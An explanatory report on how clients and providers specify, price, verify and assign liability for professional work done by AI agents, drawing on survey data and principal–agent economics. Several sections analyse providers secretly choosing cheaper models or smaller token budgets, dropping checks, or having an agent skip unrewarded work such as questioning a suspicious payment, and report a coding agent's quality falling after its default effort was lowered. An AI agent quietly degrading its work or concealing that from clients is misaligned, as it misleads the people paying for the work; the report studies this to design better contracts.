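# Specifying, checking and assigning liability for professional work done by AI agents

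## What clients buy from professionals, and what changes when an AI agent does the work

Professional services are work that organisations buy from people with specialist training, such as legal advice, audits, tax filings and management consulting. An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model, tools and data to carry out a task over many steps. Agents now do a growing part of professional work. Some clients buy this work from a law or consulting firm whose staff use agents, while others buy the agent itself from an AI company. In both cases, the client (the firm that buys the work) and the provider (the party that sells it and collects the fee) have to agree on what the work is, how the client will check it, what the fee depends on and who bears the loss if the work is wrong.

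Economists study such agreements using principal–agent theory, in which the principal is the client and the "agent" is the provider, a person or firm rather than software. The theory starts from the fact that the client cannot see most of what the provider does. *Pricing Consulting Services in the Age of Agentic AI* (Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos, 2026) treats the usual ways of charging for consulting as ways to manage the client's inability to fully observe the consultant's work or fully verify what it produced.

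### The parts of a professional service

A company that hires a law firm to review a supply contract pays for more than the memo it receives. A good lawyer will also point out problems nobody asked about, such as a clause that sends any dispute to a foreign court. The lawyer owes the company a legal duty of care, which means working to the standard of a competent member of the profession, and the company can sue for its losses if the lawyer falls short. Some tasks also require a licence. For example, only a registered auditor can sign the audit opinion that a bank or a stock exchange relies on. Professional firms usually carry indemnity insurance, so a client with a valid claim has a fair chance of collecting.

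A client who buys an AI agent gets the deliverable but has to find out what else comes with it. The agent may well flag the foreign court, depending on the model, its instructions and the documents it can access, but it will not take account of the company's plan to sell the business next year unless somebody has given it that information. The agent holds no licence. A software vendor does not take on a lawyer's duty of care merely because its software drafts legal memos, so the client's rights depend heavily on the vendor's terms. The vendor's insurance may or may not cover bad advice.

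Buyers seem to want both contractual protection and control when AI does the work. In 2026, the analyst firm HFS Research and the accounting and consulting firm EY surveyed 304 executives of very large companies for HFS's *Stop buying AI like labor*. When choosing a firm to deliver an AI-led solution, 73% considered contractual safeguards for AI performance and liability important, and 74% considered the ability to override automated decisions important.

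AI agents can now produce much of the deliverable itself. HFS describes jobs that used to occupy eight consultants and that an AI model now finishes overnight, with a few people defining the problem beforehand and reviewing and approving the result. That is an analyst's description, and the figures companies give mostly measure speed or volume. McKinsey's consultants report time savings of up to 30% on knowledge work with Lilli, the firm's in-house assistant, according to the Miami Herald's *AI is forcing McKinsey, BCG, Bain to rethink consulting fees*. In support work, TSIA's *AI Economics™ Confirmed* (2026), from a trade association for technology-services companies, credits AI with two-thirds of customer service chats at the payments company Klarna and almost 60% of internal IT tickets at the security company Palo Alto Networks. Such figures are little help to a client who needs to know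 whether a tax memo is correct. Tests in which practising professionals grade agents' deliverables are better evidence.

### Three ways of buying

A client can license an agent from an AI vendor and run it with its own staff. The vendor is then the provider, but it provides only a tool, and the client's employees set the tasks, supply the documents and decide whether the result is good enough to use. Alternatively, the client can buy a finished service from a professional firm that uses agents. That firm is the provider, the AI vendor is its supplier, and the client often has no contract with the vendor. The client can also build the agent in-house on a rented model. It is then its own provider, and the model company sells it computing by the unit.

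The choice decides where the missing parts of the service have to come from.

| Part of the service | Licensed agent | Finished service from a firm | Agent built in-house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliverable | The vendor's agent, under the client's staff | The firm, using agents | The client's own agent |
| Judgment about what nobody asked | The client's staff | The firm's professionals, if they read the work closely | The client's staff |
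| Duty of care | Little beyond the vendor's contract terms | The firm | No outside party for the work itself |
| Licence and signature | Licensed staff where the law allows it, otherwise an outside professional | The firm | Licensed staff where the law allows it, otherwise an outside professional |
| Insurance | The client's own, plus anything the vendor agrees to | The firm's indemnity policy | The client's own |

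A client that licenses an agent because it costs a tenth of a law firm's fee is comparing prices for different things. A fair comparison would add to the agent's price the cost of the client's own reviewers, of an outside signature where the law requires one, and of carrying the risk.

The boundaries between these arrangements are already moving. *Why consulting giants aren't quaking at Anthropic's new AI venture* (Ward-Brennan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is going into advisory work, where the big consulting firms have concentrated on helping clients adopt AI. The Miami Herald notes that the consulting firm Bain & Company has invested in OpenAI's new Deployment Company. Technology companies also send "forward-deployed engineers" into clients' organisations to fit the system to their problems, a practice that TSIA's *The State of Professional Services 2026*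 (2026) treats as a growing part of the trade. In deals like these, one party may be both AI vendor and adviser, and the client needs to know in which role that party is signing, because an adviser normally answers for the quality of its advice, whereas software vendors commonly disclaim that responsibility.

### What the fee can depend on

Under an input contract, the client pays for time or resources, as when a law firm bills by the hour. Under an output contract, the client pays for a deliverable, such as a tax return that an accountant prepares for a set fee. Under an outcome contract, the client pays for the effect of the work, as when a consultant takes a share of what the client saves on purchasing.

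People often confuse outputs with outcomes, and AI vendors have an interest in the confusion, since "pay for outcomes" sounds better than "pay per document". Bain's *AI Pricing* distinguishes the two by who carries the quality risk. If the vendor collects its fee whether or not the work creates value, the client is paying for output. This distinction is a little blunt for professional work, because an output contract can split the risk. It can include an acceptance test, the agreed procedure that decides whether work counts as delivered. The provider then bears the risk of defects the test catches, and the client bears the risk of those it misses.

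The pricing method also affects when the provider can record revenue. Niebles, a strategist at the software company Unit4, explains that a firm that charges by the unit can recognise revenue as the client accepts each item. When the fee depends on a cost saving, the firm does not fully control the result, so under the main accounting standards it can recognise the fee only once a later reversal has become highly unlikely. That may be long after its staff have finished the work. This delay is one reason a provider might refuse an outcome contract even when it is confident of the result.

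Many contracts mix the types. LexisNexis (2025), a seller of legal software, lists a base fee plus either a success payment or a holdback (a sum that depends on agreed results) as one of the fee arrangements for law firms.

Whether any of these contracts can work depends on what the parties can know and prove. A fact is observable if the parties can see it, and verifiable if they can also prove it to a court or an arbitrator. Suppose a client sits in on a consulting team's interviews and can tell that the consultants came unprepared, and the consultants know it too. Their lack of preparation is observable, but an arbitrator who reads the file two years later will probably find no evidence of it. The date an accountant filed a return is verifiable, because the tax authority has a record. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos use "outcome observability" for how precisely a client can verify results,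 so their term combines the two ideas, although the difference matters in a dispute.

A further difficulty is that much professional work is a credence good, a service whose quality the buyer cannot judge well even after receiving it. Diners can judge a meal once they have eaten it, but a company often cannot judge a tax opinion that says it may deduct an expense. If the tax authority never examines the return, the company sees the same result whether the opinion was sound or careless.

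### Why clients paid by the hour

Hours are a poor measure of quality, but for a credence good they were a usable stand-in. A client who could not judge a tax opinion could see that a senior tax lawyer had spent thirty hours on it, compare the lawyer's rate with those of other firms, and grow suspicious if the bill showed only three hours. Hours indicated quality because careful work took time and only trained people could do it. They were also easier to prove than quality, since firms kept time records that a client could question line by line. A well-known drawback is that a firm paid by the hour gains nothing by working quickly.

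With agents, a client can no longer reliably infer from a document how much of a professional's work went into it. A legal opinion may now come from thirty hours of a lawyer's work, from ten minutes of an agent's work and two hours of a lawyer's checking, or from the agent's ten minutes with no checking, and the three versions may look alike. In Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos's terms, a firm's internal use of AI makes its true costs harder for the client to see, because the client sees only the deliverable. Hourly billing is also a problem for the provider. As Niebles points out, a firm that finishes faster with AI bills fewer hours and so loses revenue.

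The hours a qualified person spends checking still keep their meaning. A client could reasonably ask for them to be listed separately, and many seem to want something similar. In the HFS Research survey, 68% of executives rated a clear definition of human and AI roles as important in choosing a provider, and a head of sourcing at an energy company would accept a higher price if they knew "exactly what's human, what's machine, and what's shared".

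Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos argue that when a firm instead places an agent in the client's own systems, the client may see more than before. Logs record accuracy, uptime and past decisions, which makes results easier to measure. But the logs don't settle attribution, meaning how much of a result the provider's work caused and how much came from the market, other projects or the client's own staff. They conclude that many consulting contracts will therefore permanently combine fixed and outcome fees. They base this argument on a formal model, which they compared with the public pricing of five companies, and they claim only that it is plausible, not proven. One of the five, Accenture, has given money to Brynjolfsson's research lab at Stanford, though not for this study.

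Clients have still been slow to give up hourly billing. In a typical deal described by HFS, a financial firm receives a proposal for regulatory reporting that lists an eight-member team for twelve weeks, although an AI system will do much of the analysis in hours. Neither side knows what a fair price would be, so both fall back on time and materials (hours at agreed rates plus expenses) because it feels safer.

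### How common outcome pricing is

The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reports that OpenAI has begun offering some major customers the option of paying only when its AI completes a task, and names Salesforce among the vendors trying to charge this way. The example is customer support, and a completed task may be an output rather than an outcome. McKinsey told reporters in London in November 2025 that about a quarter of its global fees come from outcome-based pricing. The Miami Herald explains that such deals usually keep a floor of fixed costs, so McKinsey would probably lose well under a quarter of its income if every client missed its target.

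Counts across many sellers are far lower. *The 2026 state of AI agent pricing* (Patel, 2026), a study by the billing-software company Orb, found that three of 80 AI agent companies (3.8%) used outcome-based pricing. The share was 4.5% in 2025, but the drop means little because Orb's 2025 percentages fit a sample of 66, which would also make it three companies. Hybrid pricing, typically a subscription plus a charge for usage, was at 95%. TSIA puts outcome-based pricing at just under 3% of all professional services deals, but it studies technology companies, so those deals are mostly things like software implementation, not audits or legal advice. Among vendors that meter their AI, Bain found that about 10% charge by outcome, 55% by output and 35% by effort, such as tokens or credits. Bain also found that about four in five vendors sell fixed capacity with no refund for what the customer leaves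 unused, which is closer to an input contract, whatever the vendor calls it.

Many buyers are open to paying for outcomes, but few have contracts based mainly on them. In HFS Research's *CX buyers want outcome-based pricing, yet their contracts still pay for effort*, 76% of clients were open to outcome-based or gainshare pricing (a split of the savings) and 5% had it as their main contract. These clients were buying customer-experience services, such as call centres, where results are easier to count than in law or consulting, so the share is unlikely to be higher in professional work. In HFS's survey with EY, which covers professional services directly, 39% of companies had used outcome-based pricing in the past two years, against 73% for time and materials. The 39% may include companies that tried it only once. In a third HFS survey, 17% of retailers and consumer-goods companies said they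 materially use outcome-linked pricing in their service contracts.

Differing definitions also account for some of the spread. *Indian IT firms see uptick in outcome-based deals driven by AI* (Malik, 2026) reports that 45% of the outsourcing contracts signed at the IT company Cognizant are outcome-based, while its rival Infosys has seen no significant rise. Malik's definition includes payment for actual usage, which most economists would call an input.

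Buyers may also be less willing to pay for results once they see the figures. In the HFS survey with EY, 72% of executives were comfortable with outcome-based pricing for AI delivery. But when the same executives rated ways of sharing an efficiency gain from AI, 85% liked cutting the price in proportion, to roughly $50,000, while 62% liked paying close to $200,000 for a clearly delivered outcome, however the provider achieved it. The most popular option ties the price to the provider's costs, as hourly billing does.

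Customer support is the one field where outcome pricing has taken hold. Bain's explanation is that both sides can observe a resolved conversation, attribute it to the software and write it into a contract. The software company Intercom charges for its Fin agent only when Fin resolves a query without a human. Support queries are numerous and end quickly, whereas a reorganisation plan happens once, and its effects emerge over years and are hard to separate from those of everything else the company does. Some professional and back-office work is more like customer support. HighRadius, a finance-software company, is testing outcome-linked prices for collecting what customers owe, where it is clear whether the money has come in.

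## How much of the pay should depend on results

When a contract combines a result-based payment with a fixed fee or a charge for time or usage, the client and provider have to decide how much weight each part gets. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos derive an answer from principal–agent theory. A provider that earns more when the work goes well has a reason to work harder, but it also bears the risk that the work goes badly for reasons outside its control, and it will charge for that risk. They look for the point at which a slightly stronger incentive stops being worth the extra charge.

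### The model step by step

A client hires a provider for one project. The provider chooses an effort level, e, that the client cannot see. Each unit of effort is worth V to the client, so the project is worth V × e. Effort costs the provider ke²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the one before. The constant k measures how expensive effort is for the provider, and it is low for a firm with good tools and reusable material.

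The client sees two imperfect signals of effort. The outcome signal, y, measures what the work achieved, such as a cost saving. The cost signal, t, records what the provider put in, such as the hours on an invoice. Each equals the true effort plus some random error, or noise. "Outcome" is broader here than in "outcome contract", because y can also be a quality score for a deliverable. The contract is

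pay = α + βy × y + βc × t

where α is a fixed fee, βy is the amount added for each unit of measured outcome, and βc is the amount added for each unit of recorded input. Under hourly billing, βc is essentially the hourly rate and βy is zero.

A provider with this contract does best by choosing an effort of (βy + βc) / k. Only the sum of the two rates affects how hard it works, and this sum, s, is the strength of the incentive. If the provider did not mind risk, the client would set s equal to V, so that the provider earned the full value of any extra effort. But both signals partly reflect luck, and a provider that dislikes uncertain income wants compensation for it. The amount is

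(r / 2) × (βy²σy² + βc²σc²)

where r measures how much the provider dislikes risk, and σy² and σc² are the variances of the two signals (the average squared size of their errors). The client has to cover this amount, or the provider will turn the job down.

The client can reach the same s with different mixtures of βy and βc. The cheapest mixture weights each signal inversely to its variance:

βy / βc = σc² / σy²

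If recorded hours are four times as noisy as the measured outcome, the outcome gets four-fifths of the weight. Combining the signals this way leaves a noise of Σ = σy²σc² / (σy² + σc²), which is smaller than the noise in either signal alone. The joint gain of the two parties is then Vs/k − s²/2k − rΣs²/2, that is, the value of the work minus the cost of effort and the charge for risk. It is largest at

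s∗ = V / (1 + rkΣ)

If either signal is perfect, Σ is zero and s∗ equals V. As both signals get noisier, or the provider becomes more risk-averse, s∗ falls towards zero and the contract approaches a flat fee.

Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos show that bargaining power changes only the fixed fee α, so a client with strong bargaining power should push for a lower α and leave the two rates alone. Even a client with all the bargaining power will overpay some providers, because it does not know their k. A firm whose AI tools make the work cheap can accept a contract designed for a slower firm and keep the difference.

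### What makes a signal worth using

The weighting rule extends the informativeness principle, which Holmstrom (1979) proved in *Moral hazard and observability*. The principle is that both parties can gain from adding a signal to a contract exactly when the signal contains information about the provider's effort that the result alone does not.

Holmstrom's example is a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine runs before it breaks down. Some breakdowns come from a component the repairman can't control. If the owner can find out which component failed, the best contract pays the repairman more when it was the one he can't control. The owner can also get the same care for less money, because the repairman bears less of the risk of bad luck. A consultant whose project missed its savings target because raw materials became more expensive is in much the same position.

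Even a very noisy signal helps if it costs nothing to collect. Holmstrom's proof does not show how much it helps, which matters once the client has to pay for inspection. The proof also relies on a technical assumption, which *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) replaces with a more general condition.

### Why better logging has a limit

Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos split σy², the variance of the noise in the outcome signal, into measurement error and attribution risk. Measurement error is the gap between the recorded result and the actual one. Attribution risk comes from everything besides the provider's effort that affects the actual result. An agent's logs can reduce measurement error almost to zero, but they don't reduce attribution risk, because they don't show what would have happened without the provider.

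As an illustration, let V = 1, rk = 1 and σc² = 4, and compare document review, in which lawyers or agents search a large set of files for the relevant ones, with strategy advice. Little except the reviewer's work affects whether a review finds the right files, so assume its attribution noise is 0.1. A company's profits after a new strategy depend on many other things, so assume attribution noise is 4 for strategy advice. Measurement noise is 0.9 in both cases. For document review, σy² is 0.1 + 0.9 = 1, Σ is (1 × 4) / (1 + 4) = 0.8, and s∗ is 1 / 1.8 = 0.56. With perfect measurement, σy² falls to 0.1 and s∗ rises to 0.91.

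| | Document review | Strategy advice |
|---|---|---|
| s∗ with measurement noise | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| s∗ with perfect measurement | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| Outcome's share of the weight, with measurement noise | 80% | 45% |
| Outcome's share of the weight, with perfect measurement | 98% | 50% |

With V = 1, s∗ also equals the fraction of the greatest possible joint gain that the contract achieves. Perfect logging raises that fraction from 56% to 91% for document review, but only from 31% to 33% for strategy advice, so better logging is worth little to a strategy client. The outcome's share of the weight cannot exceed σc² / (attribution noise + σc²), however good the logs are. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos expect hybrid contracts to last because of this ceiling.

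The cost signal matters a lot for strategy advice. Suppose the provider starts using AI internally and its hours no longer give any information about effort, so that σc² becomes infinite. Then s∗ falls only slightly for document review, from 0.56 to 0.50, but it falls from 0.31 to 0.17 for strategy advice. If the client instead obtained a more reliable record of the professionals' work, so that σc² fell from 4 to 1, s∗ for strategy advice would rise to 0.55. That gain is much larger than the gain from measuring outcomes perfectly, and it strengthens the case for listing qualified people's hours separately.

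### Five forms of contract

The usual ways of charging for professional work appear in the model as special cases.

| Form | Results | Provider's effort and costs | What the client pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly | Hard to measure or attribute | Easy to verify | A rate for each hour |
| Fixed fee | Easy to measure and attribute | Easy to verify | A set sum on completion |
| Retainer | Hard to measure or attribute | Hard to verify | A flat fee for being available |
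| Outcome | Easy to measure and attribute | Hard to verify | A share of the measured result |
| Hybrid | Partly observable | Partly observable | A base fee plus one or both variable parts |

Pay for document review should be close to outcome-based once the client can test accuracy, for instance by having senior lawyers reread a sample. The price per document would then rise or fall with the accuracy they find. Commercially, this is an output contract with an acceptance test, because the client is not paying for winning the lawsuit.

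A fixed fee works well for a bank reconciliation, which matches a company's own records against its bank statements, because the client can check the finished work line by line. The fee must depend on passing that check, because in the model a payment that the provider receives regardless of the result induces no effort. A fixed fee for a tax opinion that the client cannot judge is close to such a payment. Buyers seem to like fixed fees when the deliverable is the point of the work. Forrester's *Outcome-Based Pricing in IT Sustainability Services* found that they consistently preferred fixed-fee or time-limited contracts for work such as first-time sustainability reporting.

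Strategy advice is a hybrid with modest variable pay, and it moves towards a retainer as AI makes the consultants' hours less informative.

### Baselines and holdouts

Attribution risk falls only if the client can estimate what would have happened without the provider. The simplest aid is a baseline, a record of costs or performance before the work starts. *方法论没有死，价格死了* (李, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, cites a TSIA survey in which fewer than 10% of companies recorded a client's baseline before a project. TSIA's executive director, Thomas Lah, advises sellers to avoid outcome pricing unless they know what the client currently spends on the task.

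If the client only compares results with a baseline from before the work began, the provider gets credit for everything else that changed in the meantime. A better method is a randomised holdout, in which the client withholds some cases from the provider at random and compares the results of the two groups.

Suppose an AI agent chases 8,000 overdue invoices while the client's staff handle another 2,000 chosen at random. Customers pay 66% of the agent's invoices and 60% of the staff's, so the agent has added six percentage points. A fee on everything the agent collected would mostly reward it for money the staff would have collected anyway. A recession would affect both groups, so comparing them removes most of the luck but leaves a sampling error of about 2.4 points either way. With a tenth as many invoices, the margin would be about 7.5 points, more than the six-point gain. If the fee depends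 on the difference between the groups, the client pays less when its staff collect more, so the contract should fix in advance who handles the staff's invoices and how.

Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos recommend holdouts and controlled rollouts but accept that many projects cannot support them. A bank could try a new lending process in half of its branches, but a company that reorganises its head office has nothing to compare it with. In such cases, they advise keeping to a hybrid or a retainer, however precise the measurements are.

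### How well the cases fit

Palantir, a data-analysis company, is one of two cases the paper uses to illustrate the model. It used to build custom systems for each client, much as a consulting firm would. It now sells standard platforms for a subscription plus a charge for computing, and some contracts include payments tied to outcomes. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos attribute the change to platforms making results easier to measure and costs harder to see. The case fits the model only loosely. They acknowledge that the platforms mostly record usage, which is an input and so should carry less weight once costs are harder to see. Most software companies also charge by subscription.

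They describe Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents, as combining subscription, usage and outcome payments, in line with the model's recommendation. The price list, however, looks more like a set of alternatives. Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing* lists usage credits at $500 per 100,000, conversations at $2 each, unmetered employee use at $125 per user per month, and $2 for each issue that its Help Agent resolves. Customers cannot use credits and conversations in the same organisation's account. Some plans mix the types, such as a $5 monthly licence that requires credits. But when Salesforce announced payment per resolution in June 2026, it made the agent's usage unmetered during those interactions, so the outcome fee replaces the usage fee.

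Some customers wanted less variable pay. TechRadar's *Salesforce says per-user pricing will be new AI norm* reported in December 2025 that Salesforce was returning to per-user prices because customers wanted predictable bills. Forrester's *AI Agents Become Economic Actors* describes a Salesforce licence that gives unlimited use for a fixed fee over two or three years. This is close to a retainer, even though results in this business are unusually easy to count.

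Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos claim only that their argument is plausible. Its agreement with public pricing practices adds little support, because those practices helped inspire the model. The idea of the two signals came partly from informal talks with three senior executives at Accenture, the lab's donor, which had no right to review the paper. Older research on human contractors is better evidence for the outcome side of the model. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos cite a study of IT outsourcing by Fitoussi and Gurbaxani (2012), which found that the incentives in a contract depend on how measurable its objective is.

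### Which assumptions hold for AI sellers

The limit on outcome pay depends on the provider disliking risk. Harris and Raviv (1979) proved that monitoring the provider's actions brings no gain when the provider is indifferent to risk, and setting r to zero in the formula gives s∗ = V however noisy the signals are. A vendor with thousands of small customers is close to indifferent, since good and bad luck average out. Lowering rk from 1 to 0.1 raises s∗ for strategy advice from 0.31 to 0.82, even with the noisy measurement. So difficult attribution is a weaker reason for a large vendor to refuse outcome pay than for a ten-person consultancy. Averaging fails when clients share the bad luck, as in a recession or when a faulty model update damages the work for all of them at once. It also fails for very large projects. 李 reports that McKinsey and Amazon's cloud business formed a joint group in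 January 2026 to charge by results on transformation projects of more than $1 billion. No firm has enough projects of that size to average over.

The formula can also require terms that few providers would sign. For document review with perfect measurement and k = 1, the fixed fee is about −0.37, so the provider would pay the client at the start and earn it back through results. This is partly because the model sets the value of the provider's other opportunities to zero. Still, if a provider cannot or will not pay up front, the contract has to either weaken its incentives or let it earn more than the model allows.

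In the model, by contrast, the client is indifferent to risk, but Salesforce's customers evidently were not. Salesforce's chief revenue officer said the company would accept the risk of losing money on heavy users under flat pricing, according to TechRadar's *Salesforce says it's OK with losing money on AI agents*. Where the seller can bear risk more easily than the buyer, a flat price has a value the model leaves out.

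When software does the work, effort consists largely of computing power and the choice of model, and a provider can save on both without the client noticing. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) points out that charging by the token (the unit of text a model processes) rewards wordiness, while a subscription rewards saving on quality. The paper's example is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose work on complex engineering tasks got worse. Its creator, Boris Cherny, attributed this to letting the model decide how long to think and setting the default effort to medium. This is a particular problem for retainers. A lawyer on a flat retainer still has a reputation and professional duties to think about, but a vendor on a flat fee can reduce the effort behind every client's work by changing one setting.

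Letting the provider choose the model also makes effort jump, whereas in Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos it rises smoothly. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026), the provider receives a share of the value of its answers and secretly picks a model and a token budget. Accuracy rises with the budget but levels off at a ceiling set by the model. Suppose a cheap model levels off at 60% accuracy and is worth running for the provider once its share exceeds 4%, while a strong model levels off at 90% and needs a share of 10%. The paper's formulas then imply that the provider switches to the strong model only when its share reaches about 50%, at which point accuracy jumps from 55% to 72%. The client would do better to offer 20% and accept 48% accuracy from the cheap model, because the larger share costs more than the improvement is worth.

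If the contract could name the model and the client could verify it, a share of 32% would get 62% accuracy from the strong model, and the client would be better off than under either of the other deals. Naming the model in the contract and logging which one ran can therefore be a better use of money than a larger bonus. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) also finds that affordable inspection removes the hidden-effort problem when it reveals which model ran. Sreenivas and Larson tested their theory on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, where accuracy is far easier to score than in legal or consulting work.

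Finally, effort in Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos's model is a single quantity, and both signals track all of it. But a lawyer reviewing a contract divides attention between the clauses on the client's checklist and problems nobody listed, and an accuracy score covers only the checklist. A larger bonus for accuracy can then draw attention away from the unlisted problems.

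## What a contract cannot specify

Most professional jobs, like the lawyer's contract review, combine work that the client can count with work that it can't. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) analyzes how paying a bonus for the counted work affects the uncounted work.

### Paying for the countable part of a job

Suppose a provider uses an AI agent to close a client's accounts every month. The contract pays $1 for each of the 5,000 items the agent reconciles, plus $2,000 if the books close within three working days. One item, a $48,000 payment to a supplier, reconciles because it matches both the invoice and the bank statement. But the supplier's bank details changed a week before the payment, which can be a sign of fraud, and a careful accountant would phone the supplier. The provider earns its $1 without the call, and calling might delay the close by a day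 and cost it the $2,000 bonus.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the provider devotes attention t₁ to a task nobody can measure (here, noticing odd transactions) and t₂ to a task the client can measure (reconciling items). The burden on the provider depends only on the total, t₁ + t₂, so attention to one task makes attention to the other more burdensome. The provider doesn't mind working up to a point, so it will supply some total, t̄, without a bonus. The client pays a fixed fee plus α for each unit of measured work. If t₁ is zero, the whole job is worth nothing to the client.

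If α is above zero, the provider earns more by giving extra attention to reconciling but not to odd transactions, so it sets t₁ to zero and the client gets nothing of value. If α is zero, the provider doesn't care how it divides t̄, so it will follow the client's instructions. The best contract is therefore a fixed fee.

This holds even if the provider is indifferent to risk, as a vendor with thousands of customers nearly is, because the bonus does harm by shifting the provider's attention toward the work it rewards.

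Less extreme assumptions give a similar answer. Suppose the client can measure reconciling perfectly, a unit of effort on either task is worth 1 to the client, and the provider would do some checking without a bonus. Let g be how strongly the two tasks compete for attention, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). With a simple quadratic cost, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula gives a best bonus of 1 − g. The client should pay the full value of reconciling when g is 0, half when g is 0.5 and a fifth when g is 0.8. If reading every invoice makes the odd ones easier to spot, g is negative and the bonus should be higher than 1.

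It is not obvious how large g is for an AI agent. An agent can go through all 5,000 items a second time looking for anomalies, which uses some computing but takes nothing away from the first pass. Somebody still has to follow up what it finds, by phoning the supplier and deciding whether to hold up the close. The tasks probably compete mostly for the provider's staff and budget.

The fixed fee also works only if t̄ is above zero. As with retainers, this is a safer assumption for a professional firm than for a software vendor, which pays for computing from the first token. If the vendor's t̄ is close to zero, a flat fee buys very little work on either task.

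They also suggest changing the job instead of the pay. A client that can split the work should give the easily measured tasks to one party with strong incentives and the hard-to-measure tasks to another with weak ones. For example, the agent's provider could be paid per reconciled item, while an independent accountant looks for unusual payments for a fixed fee. The proof assumes that the client can group tasks however it likes, which fails if the accountant has to redo the reconciliation to find unusual payments.

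Another option is to measure more of the job before raising the bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that home remodelling contracts rarely include a bonus or penalty for finishing on time, though delays are common and disruptive. Commercial construction contracts often do, which Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute to commercial buyers being able to specify and monitor the quality of the work, so the builder can't lower it to finish sooner.

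A client can also restrict what else the provider does. These limits help more when the work is harder to measure, because they remove competing uses of the provider's time. A client that pays an AI vendor a flat fee for advice might bar the vendor from selling its own products during the project.

Most of their evidence concerns salespeople and shop managers. Studies of the electronics industry by Anderson and Schmittlein found that firms tended to employ their own sales staff, rather than use independent representatives, where each person's sales were hard to measure. That fits the theory but doesn't show that a bonus would have harmed the unmeasured work.

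### Cutting costs without breaking the contract

A provider can also lower quality by cutting costs, even without a bonus. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) models this to examine when a government should run a service, such as a prison, and when it should pay a company to do so.

The company can put effort e into cutting costs. This saves c(e) and reduces quality by b(e). Two assumptions matter. The contract is vague enough that the cuts don't breach it, and both sides can see the loss of quality but can't prove it in court. The joint gain is c(e) − b(e) − e, and it is largest when

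c′(e) − b′(e) = 1

where c′(e) is the saving from a little more effort and b′(e) is the quality that the same effort destroys. The company keeps the saving and doesn't bear the loss of quality, so it continues until

c′(e) = 1

Further cuts save less and less, so the company cuts too much whenever cutting harms quality at all. A manager employed by the government needs its approval for each cut, so the two bargain over the net gain. The manager expects at most half of that gain and so stops at ½ × (c′(e) − b′(e)) = 1, which is too early.

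The table works this through for c(e) = 4√e and b(e) = e, in thousands of dollars.

| | Efficient level | Outside provider | In-house manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort on cutting costs | 1 | 4 | 0.44 |
| Costs saved | 4 | 8 | 2.67 |
| Quality lost | 1 | 4 | 0.44 |
| Joint gain | 2 | 0 | 1.78 |

The outside provider is $4,000 better off after paying for its effort, and the client is $4,000 worse off. With a smaller loss of quality, contracting out would produce a net gain. The outside provider also has at least as strong an incentive to improve quality as an employee, because it can charge for an improvement and is harder to replace. Hart and colleagues conclude that contracting out always lowers costs but can raise or lower quality.

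For work done by AI agents, cost-cutting effort might mean testing whether a cheaper model is good enough, dropping a second pass over the documents, or having people reread one output in fifty instead of one in ten. A contract that requires only "a monthly close in line with accounting standards" allows all of these. The problem is worse than it is for prisons, for two reasons. The client may not notice the change, and so has no reason to complain. And if 1,000 clients share one system, a unit of effort costs the vendor only a thousandth as much per client, so it keeps cutting until c′(e) is 1/1,000.

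In this model, ownership means having the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. A client can take back part of that right without building its own agent, for example with a clause requiring its consent before the provider changes the AI model or reduces the number of human checks. The clause works only if the client can find out about such changes.

Competition can solve the problem too. If buyers can judge quality and switch easily, a provider that cuts quality has to lower its price, so it bears the loss. A company buying customer support may be in that position, but one buying a credence good, such as a tax opinion, usually isn't.

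### Why contracts have gaps

A complete contract would state what each side must do in every situation that could arise. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why even simple contracts that look complete fall short of this. When two parties agree on the delivery of 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, they probably don't mean that the seller must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas.

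Some gaps exist because nobody thought of the event. Halfway through a contract for its monthly close, for example, the client might buy a subsidiary that keeps its books in another currency. Other gaps exist because covering the event isn't worth the trouble. In *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts*, Tirole (2008) considers the effort of thinking about contingencies and working out what a clause would imply, in addition to the effort of writing it. The parties save effort by using rules of thumb and leaving the contract incomplete.

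A clause is also of little use if the fact it depends on isn't verifiable. Logs can show that the agent opened the record of an unusual payment, but they are weaker evidence of how well it reasoned about the payment.

Finally, the parties may leave a gap on purpose. They may prefer to settle the details after the first year-end, when they expect to know more, or one of them may benefit from the gap. For example, a provider whose agent misreads scanned invoices has little reason to propose a clause about them, because the proposal would alert the client to the problem.

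### Renegotiating when something unexpected happens

When something happens that the contract doesn't cover, the parties can renegotiate, and how hard that is depends on the form of payment. *Incentives versus Transaction Costs* (Bajari and Tadelis, 2001) compares fixed-price contracts with cost-plus contracts, under which the client repays the provider's costs and adds a fee. A fixed price gives the provider a strong reason to keep costs down, but changes to the job lead to arguments about money. Under cost-plus, the provider does the extra work and bills for it.

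Suppose a job costs $100,000 at a fixed price and $110,000 under cost-plus, because the provider has less reason to save. If something unexpected happens, haggling and delay cost another $40,000 under the fixed price and nothing under cost-plus. Cost-plus is then cheaper on average if the chance of a surprise is above 25%. Complex jobs have more surprises, which are also more expensive to plan for, so Bajari and Tadelis conclude that fixed prices suit simple projects and cost-plus suits complex ones.

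Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis (2003), in *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement*, looked for this pattern in private building projects in Northern California. From 1995 to 2000, owners negotiated 44% of non-residential contracts and put only 18% out to open bidding, and they were more likely to negotiate the complex ones. Negotiated contracts are often cost-plus, while bid contracts usually have a fixed price. The pattern fits the theory, but Bajari and colleagues suggest that owners may also negotiate because it lets them use the builder's knowledge when designing the project.

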